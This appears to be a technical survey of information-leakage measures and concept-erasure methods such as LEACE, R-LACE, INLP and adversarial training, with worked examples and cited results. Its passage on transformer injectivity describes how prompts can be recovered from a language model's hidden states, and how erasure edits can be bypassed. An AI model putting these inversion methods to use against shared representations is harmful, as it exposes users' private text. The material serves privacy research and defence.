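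Accuracy and mutual information can rank two releases in opposite orders. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss an example by Geoffrey Smith that uses a random 128-bit key. One program publishes the whole key if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1. Another always publishes the first 17 bits. The first release has about 16.2 bits of mutual information with the key and the second has 17, so the first is slightly safer by that measure. But an extractor can recover the key from the first release with probability 1/8, and from the second with probability only 2⁻¹¹¹.

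Best-guess accuracy can also miss leakage. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a release picks out a small group of whom 40% have it. "Healthy" is still the best guess for every patient, so accuracy doesn't improve and the measured leakage is zero. But an insurer who sets prices by probability would find the release very useful.

Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2018), in *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, join the two losses with a parameter α between 1 and infinity. If the extractor gave the true value a probability of p, its *α-loss* is

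α/(α − 1) × (1 − p^((α − 1)/α))

As α approaches 1, the loss becomes −ln p, which is log loss with natural logarithms. As α goes to infinity, it becomes 1 − p, the chance of a wrong guess. If p is 1%, the loss is 4.6 at α = 1, 1.8 at α = 2 and 0.99 at α = ∞. An extractor with a high α is therefore penalized less for a confident mistake.

The extractor's best response is then to raise each true probability P(a|z) to the power α and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the two-bit example, the true probabilities after the release of Y are 80% and 20%. The extractor reports them unchanged at α = 1, reports 94% and 6% at α = 2, and puts all the probability on the likelier value at α = ∞.

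Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, put this best response into a game in which the learner may distort the data only up to a limit. The learner's problem then reduces to minimising the *Arimoto information* of order α:

I_α(A; Z) = α/(α − 1) × log₂ [ Σ_z (Σ_a P(a, z)^α)^(1/α) / (Σ_a P(a)^α)^(1/α) ]

The numerator reflects how well the extractor can do with Z, and the denominator how well it can do without Z. As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary mutual information. At α = ∞, it is the logarithm of the extractor's best-guess accuracy with Z divided by its best-guess accuracy without Z. In the two-bit example, releasing Y therefore leaks log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits about A at α = ∞, compared with 0.28 bits at α = 1.

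Kairouz and colleagues justify minimising any of these measures by claiming that each reaches its minimum only when Z and A are independent. This is true for finite α ≥ 1, but the disease example is a counterexample at α = ∞. A learner who wants independence should use a finite α, even against an extractor that makes only one guess.

### The worst case over all attributes

So far the learner has had to name A in advance. Issa and colleagues instead take the worst case over every attribute the extractor might want. Let U be any discrete attribute that depends on the input X, perhaps with some randomness of its own. The *maximal leakage* from X to Z is

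L(X → Z) = the largest possible value, over all U, of log₂ (best chance of guessing U from Z / best chance of guessing U without Z)

There is no limit on how many values U may have, so computing this looks hopeless. But when X and Z have finitely many values, Issa and colleagues prove that

L(X → Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x)

where x runs over the inputs that can actually occur.

When the learner releases Y in the two-bit example, each of the two signals is certain for some input, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the maximal leakage is 1 bit. This means some attribute becomes twice as easy to guess. Y itself is one, since the extractor's accuracy on it rises from 50% to 100%. Maximal leakage therefore counts information the learner meant to give away. If the learner cares only about attributes that depend on A alone, it can apply the formula to the path from A to Y. This gives log₂(0.8 + 0.8) ≈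 0.68 bits, which in this example equals the best-guess leakage about A.

| What the learner releases | About A, log loss (α = 1) | About A, α = 2 | About A, best guess (α = ∞) | Maximal leakage from X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Y only | 0.28 bits | 0.44 bits | 0.68 bits | 1 bit |
| X = (Y, A) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The proof that no attribute can do worse than the formula takes one step. The extractor's best chance of guessing U from Z is

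Σ_z max_u Σ_x P(x) P(u|x) P(z|x)

Replacing P(z|x) with its largest value over x can only increase this sum. The result is the best chance of guessing U without Z, multiplied by Σ_z max_x P(z|x).

Issa and colleagues show that some attribute reaches the bound by splitting each input into equally likely pieces. The four inputs of the two-bit example have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so they can be represented by ten tickets, with four belonging to (0, 0), four to (1, 1) and one to each of the other inputs. U is a ticket drawn at random from those that belong to the actual input. Without the release, the extractor has a 10% chance of guessing U. Once it knows Y, only five tickets remain possible, all equally likely, so its chance doubles to 20%.

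Maximal leakage is useful in practice because computing it requires knowing which inputs are possible but not how likely they are. The guarantee in Shokri's game, by contrast, holds only for the prior the user assumed. Maximal leakage also stays the same if the extractor chooses its attribute after seeing Z, makes several guesses, or only needs to be roughly right. For example, if an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password, a leak of 3 bits raises that chance to at most eight in a million. The measure also ranks Smith's two programs sensibly, at about 125 bits for the program that sometimes publishes the whole key and 17 bits for the other.

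Because of this caution, maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be many times larger. If the learner releases a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but flips it 45% of the time, the mutual information is 0.007 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.14 bits. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate from data, because the number of samples needed grows without limit as the rarest input becomes rarer.

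The choice of measure does not always affect what the learner should do. Liao and colleagues define a version of maximal leakage for each α and show that, when the learner must keep every released record within a fixed distance of the original, the same release rule is optimal for all α above 1. A bigger difficulty is that "all attributes" includes ones very close to the target task. A later section covers the impossibility theorems that Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) derive from this in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*.

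### An extractor with limited means

Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to recover a message, so by that measure encrypted text is no safer than the original. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a message encrypted with a known public key, which is almost useless to a reader without the private key.

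Their measure lets us specify what the extractor is able to do. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear ones or all neural networks of a certain shape. Write H_V(A | Z) for the lowest average log loss that a member of V can achieve when it sees Z, and H_V(A) for the lowest it can achieve when it sees nothing. The *usable information* about A in Z is

I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z)

Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring Z, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller families, it depends on which variable is used to predict the other, since it may be easy to compute Z from A but hard to compute A from Z.

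Suppose Z is 0 half the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, and A is 1 whenever Z is not 0 and 0 otherwise. Z determines A, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the extractor is restricted to logistic regression on Z, its predicted chance that A = 1 must rise steadily with Z, fall steadily or stay flat. Any slope that helps at Z = 1 hurts at Z = −1, so the extractor does best by predicting 50% every time, and the usable information is zero. Squaring Z first raises the usable information to 1 bit, because Z² equals A and logistic regression on Z² can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero.

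The data processing inequality says that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with the answer. An unlimited extractor gains nothing from processing such as squaring, because it could have done the same thing itself. An extractor limited to V may not be able to, and in that case the processing can help. Decryption is an extreme case, and so is much of deep learning, where each layer computes features that make the answer easier for the next layer to find. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain plenty of total information but little usable information.

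A bound on usable information is easier for the learner to achieve than a bound on mutual information, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The data processing inequality in the first section covers even extractors whose methods nobody has thought of yet. A bound on usable information covers only extractors in the family V, and an extractor that adds one step to its method may fall outside V.

Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of extractor matters on three datasets common in fairness research, covering census records, credit applications and health records. They trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of extractor, then attacked them with others. The extractors were a method that compares each case with known examples, a two-layer neural network and a three-layer one. Each kind usually extracted least from the representations trained against it. In one case,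 where the representations were trained against the comparison method, the groups looked well mixed in a plot of the features, but a two-layer network could still tell them apart. Given a random member of each group, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Usable information is easier to estimate reliably than mutual information. For families that are not too complex, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Mutual information is hard to estimate when Z has many dimensions. One popular estimator's values cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, so with 1,024 examples the estimate is at most 10 bits, however much information Z contains. Because this estimator can understate leakage, it would be a poor basis for a promise that leakage is low.

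The learner therefore has to choose between a strong guarantee that it can rarely verify and a weaker one that it can measure. But if the extractor is linear, the learner can remove all the usable information exactly. This property is called linear guardedness, and the next section explains it.

### What a language model's hidden states reveal

The gap between unlimited and limited extractors is especially wide for language models. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a vector for each token at each layer. These vectors, called *hidden states*, are representations in the sense used here, and a company might share them believing they are safer to share than the text. Many steps in the computation can give the same output for different inputs, so one might expect some of the prompt to be lost.

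Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this expectation is wrong for the standard transformer, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. With probability one, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token of the final layer, so the map from prompts to states is *injective*.

The proof fixes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is smooth enough, this function is *real-analytic*, which means that it equals its power series near each point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different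 final states. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same final state. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a final state is also zero.

The chance of a collision is still zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step is a real-analytic map. Outside another set with no volume, it can stretch or bend regions of weight space but can't flatten them into sets with no volume, so training has zero probability of moving the weights into the exceptional set.

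The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh, a random continuous starting point, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. A developer could deliberately break its guarantee, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to every layer and pointed out that the argument leaves out clipping, hard limits on the weights and low-precision arithmetic during training, all of which are common in practice. Computers also store numbers with finite precision, so an event with probability zero in the theorem could still happen on a real machine.

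Experiments suggest that two different prompts rarely produce the same hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons across six language models and found no such collisions, and the closest pairs were far above their threshold for a match. Von Strauss found none in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits, but found a small number after rounding to 4 bits. Long prompts and coarse rounding also brought the most similar pairs closer together, so different prompts are not always easy to tell apart.

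An unlimited extractor can therefore recover the whole prompt from unedited hidden states. For any attribute A of the prompt, H(A | Z) = H(A | X), the lowest value in Zhao and colleagues' range. If the prompt states A outright, H* and the guaranteed error rate are both zero. The maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible prompts, its highest possible value.

A limited extractor may need more than the last state. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm uses the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. It recovers the prompt from left to right, trying possible next tokens until one reproduces the observed state at that position, so it needs at most one pass through the vocabulary per token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from the final state alone. The threat is practical as well as theoretical. In *Recovering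 Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search method to recover 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

The learner can respond by changing the states before anyone sees them, for example by adding noise or deleting some directions. The theorem covers only the states as the model computes them.

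Injectivity also concerns only the prompt, not the knowledge stored in the weights. An untrained network with random weights is injective, so its hidden states can preserve every word of a chemistry question that it cannot answer. Injectivity therefore doesn't prevent a learner from removing a skill from a model, but it is a serious problem for a learner who sends out hidden states in place of text and promises that the text is safe.

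## Linear extractors: a game with an exact solution

A linear extractor multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and bases its guess on the total. The learner can solve the game exactly against an extractor this limited, and the solution takes little computation even for a large model.

In this version of the game, the learner edits vectors that an existing model has computed, such as hidden states, before releasing them. It doesn't train a model itself. X is the original vector of D numbers, and Z is the edited version.

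### Deleting one direction

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, limit the learner to projections. The learner picks a projection P that deletes k of the D dimensions, and the extractor picks a list of weights θ for predicting A from what remains. If A is a number and the extractor's loss is squared error, the extractor wants to minimise, and the learner to maximise,

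Σ (a_n − θ·Px_n)²

where n runs over the examples. Suppose that A and every coordinate of X average zero, which only requires subtracting the averages. Let c = Σ a_n x_n, which papers often write as Xᵀy. Up to a constant factor, c lists the covariance of each coordinate with A. Expanding the square gives

Σ a_n² − 2 θ·Pc + Σ (θ·Px_n)²

Only the middle term can bring the loss below Σ a_n², because the last term is never negative. If the learner deletes the direction c, then Pc = 0 and the middle term vanishes. The extractor then does best with θ = 0, which means guessing the average every time. No other projection is better for the learner, since the extractor can always choose θ = 0. So deleting one direction is enough, however many dimensions the data have.

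Ravfogel and colleagues write the game as if the extractor moved first, but the order makes no difference here. If θ is 0, every projection gives the same loss, and if the projection removes c, no θ does better than 0. Setting θ to 0 and removing c is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

### Categories and R-LACE

Sensitive attributes are usually categories, so the natural loss is log loss. Ravfogel and colleagues found no formula for the solution with this loss. One obstacle is that the projections do not form a convex set. In two dimensions, for example, averaging the projection that deletes the first coordinate with the one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both coordinates, which is not a projection.

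Their method, R-LACE, replaces the set of projections with its *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of them. For projections that delete k of D dimensions, the hull consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k. The learner and the extractor alternate gradient steps, and after each of its steps the learner moves its matrix back to the nearest point in the hull. At the end, the algorithm rounds the matrix to a true projection.

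Ravfogel and colleagues state that this relaxation makes the game convex-concave, but one of the two obstacles remains. With θ fixed, the log loss is convex in P, and the learner, who wants to maximise it, needs it to be concave. Their training runs did not converge smoothly, so they regularly froze P and trained an extractor against it to convergence, which approximates the extractor's best response. They stopped once that extractor did no better than always guessing the more common class.

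R-LACE worked well at hiding gender in professional biographies. A linear classifier could identify gender from the language model BERT's vectors 99.3% of the time. After R-LACE deleted one dimension, accuracy fell to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at identifying professions fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%.

### Why repeated deletion removes too much

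An earlier method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict A, deletes the direction of its weights, and repeats on what remains. *Null It Out* (2020) used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. On the BERT biographies, gender accuracy was still 99.0% after one round and reached chance after about 100, by which point accuracy on professions had fallen to 71.9%.

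INLP needs so many rounds because the best predictor's weights usually point in a different direction from c. Suppose Y and A are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and X = (Y, Y + A). The four possible points are then

| X | Y | A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 |

Here c = (0, 4), so the learner only needs to delete the second coordinate, and the first still predicts Y perfectly. But the best linear predictor of A is the second coordinate minus the first, so INLP starts by deleting the direction (−1, 1). This leaves each point's position along the diagonal, which is proportional to 3, 1, −1 and −3 in the order of the table. A linear regression on that position still explains 20% of the variance in A. A second round removes the remaining information about A, but also removes Y, because no dimensions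 are left.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a single projection to remove the difference between the mean vectors of the two classes. In the paper's experiments, this hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the word vectors less.

### Equal means and the LEACE formula

When A has two values, the difference between the class means is a multiple of c, so the direction that solves the regression game also solves the classification game. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a theorem that covers any number of classes. Z *linearly guards* A if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector.

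With a convex loss, equal class means are enough to stop a linear predictor from doing better than the best constant guess. Replacing every point with the mean of its class cannot raise the predictor's average loss. If the class means are equal, this makes all the points identical, so the predictor gives the same answer for each. Its original loss was therefore at least the loss of guessing that answer every time.

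For the other direction, take log loss and a binary A, coded 0 or 1. The best constant guess is p, the probability that A is 1. If no linear predictor can improve on this guess, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero when the weights are zero. That slope is the average of (p − A)X, which is minus the covariance of X and A. The covariance is therefore zero, so the class means are equal.

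Many edits make the means equal, and Belrose and colleagues derive the one that changes the data least. Let S be the covariance matrix of X and θ = S⁻¹c, which is proportional to the weights of the best linear predictor. For centred data and a binary A, the edit is

Z = X − c (θ·X)/(θ·c)

The learner uses the best predictor to measure how strongly each point signals A, then moves the point along c to cancel the signal. INLP uses θ for both steps, so it fails to equalise the means. With more classes, the learner rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the directions that covary with A, and undoes the rescaling. This edit deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left the tags detectable.

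In the four-point example, the formula turns (Y, Y + A) into (Y, Y), moving the points by an average squared distance of 1. Replacing the second coordinate with zero gives (Y, 0) and an average squared distance of 2. The formula moves the points less because it removes only A from the second coordinate and keeps Y, which is unrelated to A.

"Least" means the lowest average squared distance among all edits that consist of a linear map and a shift. The same edit is best however the learner weights the coordinates of Z, because the covariance condition applies to each coordinate separately and the learner can find the best replacement for each one on its own.

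### What a small edit preserves

Even a small change to the data can do harm. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) extends the formula to also preserve the covariance between the data and Y exactly. When A and Y are binary, this is possible unless their covariances with the data lie along the same line.

They also prove that the choice between such edits often doesn't matter. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear model retrained from scratch without regularisation makes the same predictions after either. In the four-point example, this is because (Y, 0) and (Y, Y) contain the same information. The size of the edit matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model, or when retraining penalises large weights.

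Preserving one direction exactly while deleting another also causes large distortions if the two directions are close together. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, any linear edit that does this must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99 the factor is about 7, and the edit stretches any noise in those vectors too.

The learner can also be left with no dimensions to keep. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second vector as the sensitive attribute. When that vector has as many coordinates as X and the covariance matrix between the two is invertible, the only edit that satisfies the LEACE condition sets every coordinate of X to zero.

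### The XOR case

Suppose X is equally likely to be any of (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and A records whether the two signs agree. The mean of X is (0, 0) whether the signs agree or differ. By the theorem, X already linearly guards A, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A logistic regression gives every point a probability of 50%. But the product of the coordinates is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so an extractor that multiplies them always predicts A correctly.

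Real data can also contain nonlinear signals. After R-LACE brought linear classifiers close to chance at predicting gender from word vectors, a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it correctly more than 90% of the time. Methods such as the density matching in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) try to remove these signals too. The next section covers the game against neural extractors.

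The theorem does not bound a linear extractor's accuracy, because the 0-1 loss is not convex. In the XOR case, predicting "agree" when the coordinates sum to more than 1 is correct on three of the four points. For a more extreme case, let Z be a single number that is 1 with probability 99% and −99 otherwise when A is 1, with the signs reversed when A is 0. Both class means are zero, so Z linearly guards A, but the sign of Z predicts A correctly 99% of the time.

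A learner who checks an edit by fitting a logistic regression to the same data will miss any signal that remains on new data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this regression must score at chance, whatever the data. On new data, the class means will differ slightly. When the original signal is strong, the rescaled squared difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples used to fit the edit.

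### When the secret is correlated with the task

In the two-bit example, where X = (Y, A) and the bits agree 80% of the time, LEACE makes the second coordinate constant and turns the first into Y − 0.6A + 0.3. This number averages 0.5 whether A is 0 or 1, but it takes a different value for each of the four combinations of Y and A, so anyone who knows the formula can recover both bits.

| What the learner releases | Information a logistic regression can use about A | Best accuracy on A with a linear threshold | Best accuracy on A with any method | Best accuracy on Y |
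| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = (Y, A) | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| X after LEACE | 0 bits | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Y only | 0.28 bits | 80% | 80% | 100% |

By the linear measure, the LEACE release is safer than releasing Y alone, but against an unlimited extractor it is as bad as releasing everything. An extractor who already knows Y doesn't need a nonlinear method, because among cases with the same Y, the released number is always 0.6 lower when A is 1.

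He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear guardedness. Suppose an edit gives A = 0 and A = 1 the same mean within each value of Y, m₁ when Y = 1 and m₀ when Y = 0. The overall means for the two values of A then differ by β(m₁ − m₀), where β is how much more often Y is 1 when A is 1 than when A is 0. This difference is zero only if Y and A are unrelated or the edit has removed the linear signal about Y. So if A is correlated with Y, a release that keeps this signal cannot guard A both overall and within each value of Y.

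Their alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE, guards A only within each value of Y and accepts the leakage from what Y itself reveals about A. In the two-bit example, this means releasing Y alone. They tested it on vectors computed from chest X-rays, where Y was a collapsed lung and A was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A tube was present in about 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and about 1% of the others. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who had only the vectors did worse than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone. The conditional version recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear models had lost to LEACE. Its leakage within each diagnosis was close to LEACE's level, but not zero.

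### Editing inside a model

The formula takes little enough compute to use on a language model's hidden states while the model runs. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that subtracting a concept's direction from the hidden state, a common way of steering generative models, is a special case of LEACE for data with mean zero, equal variances and no correlations.

However, later layers may undo an edit made at one layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed the linear signal for a measure of spatial extent from a model's hidden states. One attention step later, a linear predictor could read that measure almost as well as if there had been no edit. The later computation was nonlinear and could rebuild the signal from information LEACE had left in place.

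Belrose and colleagues address this by editing every layer in order, fitting each edit to the states that the earlier edits produce. When they removed part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random dimensions had no measurable effect. Parts of speech are close to the worst case, since a language model needs them to predict almost every word. An extractor with the original weights can also bypass the protection by running the model without the edits.

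### Models trained on the edited data

Outsiders may see only the predictions of another model trained on Z. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) ask in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* whether those predictions can reveal A. The data processing inequality does not answer this question for limited extractors.

Suppose A is equally often 0 and 1, and no linear threshold on Z guesses it with an accuracy above 50% + ε. If the new model is a linear classifier with two possible answers, its rate of positive answers can differ between the groups A = 0 and A = 1 by at most 2ε. If the difference were larger, its answers would be a guess at A that was right more often than 50% + ε. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove a similar result for log loss when the classifier can output only two different probabilities.

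Both results assume protection against linear thresholds, and equal class means do not provide it. In the XOR case, ε is 25%, and a classifier that checks whether the coordinates add up to more than 1 labels as positive half of the points whose signs agree and none of the points whose signs differ.

With more than two answers, the protection can disappear entirely. A multiclass linear classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. In the XOR case, a classifier with the four weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies the quadrant a point lies in, and the quadrant determines A. This is possible because choosing the largest of several linear scores is a nonlinear operation. The same construction works whenever straight cuts divide the data into regions where A is constant.

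To test this on real data, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies, after which linear models beat the majority guess by at most two percentage points. They then trained a multiclass linear classifier to choose labels from which a second linear classifier could predict gender. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. An ordinary profession classifier isn't trained to choose such labels, and in their two-answer experiments ordinary classifiers leaked much less than ones trained to leak. But an extractor who holds Z can train any model, and two linear classifiers joined by eight labels form a small neural network.

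## Neural extractors: adversarial training and its failures

The learner can use a formula to find its best response to a linear extractor. No such formula exists for a neural extractor, so the learner has to train one and measure how well it does. For several years the standard defence was to train this extractor against the encoder, the network that computes Z. Learners treated the encoder as safe once the extractor could do no better than guess.

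### Training an encoder against an extractor

Edwards and Storkey use four networks. The encoder turns X into Z, a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z, a predictor estimates Y from Z, and an extractor estimates A from Z. Their joint loss is

L = αC + βD + γE

C is the decoder's squared error and E is the predictor's log loss. D is minus the extractor's log loss, so it rises as the extractor improves. The extractor is trained to raise L, and the other three networks are trained to lower it. Only C and E train the encoder to retain information.

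The networks train on small random batches of data. After one batch, the extractor takes a gradient step that raises L while the other three networks stay fixed. After the next, those three take a step that lowers L while the extractor stays fixed. Edwards and Storkey considered it unrealistic to find the extractor's best response before every encoder step, and they describe strict alternation as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence.

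Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used *gradient reversal*, a method from domain adaptation that updates the encoder and the extractor at the same time. It places an extra layer between them that passes Z forward unchanged. During training, the gradient, which determines how each network's weights change, flows back from the extractor to the encoder, and the layer multiplies it by −λ. The same step therefore improves the extractor's guesses and changes the encoder to make them worse.

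The extractor in this process is only a stand-in for the real one. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) describes training as a three-player game between an encoder, a predictor and a proxy extractor. Once the learner has frozen the encoder, the real extractor collects the encoder's outputs and trains on them from scratch. This is the Stackelberg order of play, in which the learner moves first and uses the proxy to anticipate the real extractor's move.

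### The fresh-extractor test

Elazar and Goldberg tested how good the proxy is. They trained an encoder on 166,000 tweets to predict whether the emojis they had removed from each tweet were positive or negative. The sensitive attribute was the tweet author's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data, so a blind guess at either variable would be right half the time.

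With no defence, an extractor trained on Z identified race 64.5% of the time. With gradient reversal, the proxy's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there for the rest of training, measuring 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy on the target task fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new extractor with the same architecture on the same tweets. It scored 56.0% on 10,000 test tweets, which is twelve standard errors above chance.

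They repeated the test with a second target task (predicting whether a tweet mentions another user) and with other attributes. The proxy's accuracy finished close to 50% every time.

| Target task | Sensitive attribute | Fresh extractor, no defence | Fresh extractor, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
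| Mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The defence removed over half of the leakage in the first row, but only about a sixth in the gender row. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because fresh extractors scored between 58% and 64% even on the tweets the encoder trained on. If the encoder had cleaned only those tweets, the extractors would have failed on them. On tweets the encoder had never processed, the fresh extractor for race and sentiment scored 59.7%.

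Stronger proxies helped only a little. For race and sentiment, Elazar and Goldberg widened the proxy from 300 hidden units to up to 8,000, and no size reduced the leakage. Tripling λ raised the fresh extractor's score to 60.2%, and with a λ of 5 the encoder could not learn the target task at all. Training against five proxies at once lowered the score to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder again learned nothing useful. Restarting the proxy from random weights every few passes did not help either.

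### Why the proxy falls behind

A proxy may score 50% because Z contains no information about A. It may also score 50% because the encoder keeps changing how Z expresses A, as in the flip game, so the proxy is always learning an outdated code. A fresh extractor has an easier task because the encoder is frozen and the code no longer changes.

The training signal makes this worse. Let p be the probability that the proxy gives to the true value of A. The encoder is trained to lower log p, and the slope of log p with respect to the proxy's score for the true value is 1 − p. This slope is 0.01 when the proxy gives the true value 99% probability, and 0.5 when the proxy is at chance (p = 0.5). The encoder therefore gets a signal 50 times stronger when the proxy is at chance than when it detects the leak with 99% confidence.

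Edwards and Storkey had noticed the problem: a proxy that is too good gives weak gradients, and one that is too poor gives uninformative ones. They tried pausing the proxy when its accuracy rose above 90% and pausing the encoder when it fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, replaced these cut-offs with a sliding scale. If g is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value in a batch, the scaling factor is

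max(0, accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

With g = 50%, a proxy that is right 75% of the time gives a factor of 0.5, and one that guesses gives 0. The second part of the method freezes the trained encoder, adds a new one on top, and starts again. By the data processing inequality, the new encoder cannot bring back information that the old one destroyed. Knobbout reports that the method hides A and reconstructs X better than Edwards and Storkey's. However, the factor still depends on the proxy, so if the proxy gets stuck at chance, the pressure to remove A disappears even if Z still contains information about A.

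### What a failed extraction proves

Any trained extractor gives only a lower bound on leakage. Its true average log loss ℓ cannot be below H(A | Z), so

I(A; Z) ≥ H(A) − ℓ

An extractor's success proves that the information is present, but its failure may only mean that the extractor was poor. In the race and sentiment experiment, an accuracy of 56% implies, by Fano's inequality, a leakage of at least 0.01 bits, but the actual leakage could be as high as the full 1 bit.

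Fresh extractors can fail badly too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes an encoder whose outputs fresh neural networks could use to predict gender no better than chance. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates classes by measuring similarity to known examples, was right about 80% of the time on the same outputs. After Akbari and colleagues compressed the outputs to fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original outputs had contained the information in a form that was hard for a network to train on, so a learner who tested them only with neural networks would have declared the encoder safe.

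### Removing the reason to invert the code

The standard loss rewards the encoder for making the proxy confidently wrong. Suppose A is a fair bit and the proxy gives the true value a probability of 1%. The proxy's log loss is high, so the encoder scores very well, but anyone who reverses the proxy's answers is nearly always right about A.

Roy and Boddeti instead trained the encoder to maximise the entropy of the proxy's prediction, which pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for every value of A. A prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits whichever value is true, so inverting the code does not help the encoder. Training the encoder also no longer requires the value of A for each example, because the entropy depends only on the prediction. The game is no longer zero-sum, since the proxy still minimises its log loss.

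If the proxy always gave its best response, this change would make no difference, because the proxy's average log loss and the average entropy of its predictions would both be H(A | Z). The new objective matters only because real proxies lag behind their best response. In a toy game where each player had a single weight, Roy and Boddeti found that the encoder and proxy circled the equilibrium under the standard objective but converged to it under the entropy objective.

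They also trained encoders to recognise 38 people from photographs while hiding which of five directions the light came from. Accuracy on identity was 89% with both objectives. The extractor's accuracy on lighting was 57% with the standard objective and 40% with the entropy objective, still above the 20% expected from blind guessing. The method still relies on a proxy, and a badly trained proxy can give uncertain predictions of A even when Z reveals it.

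### Extractors with exact solutions

Another option is to train against an extractor simple enough to solve exactly. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) uses a linear extractor and a linear predictor, both with squared error. LEACE removes A and otherwise changes as little as possible, but this encoder balances predicting Y against hiding A. It minimises (1 − λ)J_Y − λJ_A, where J_Y and J_A are the lowest errors that linear models can achieve on Y and A.

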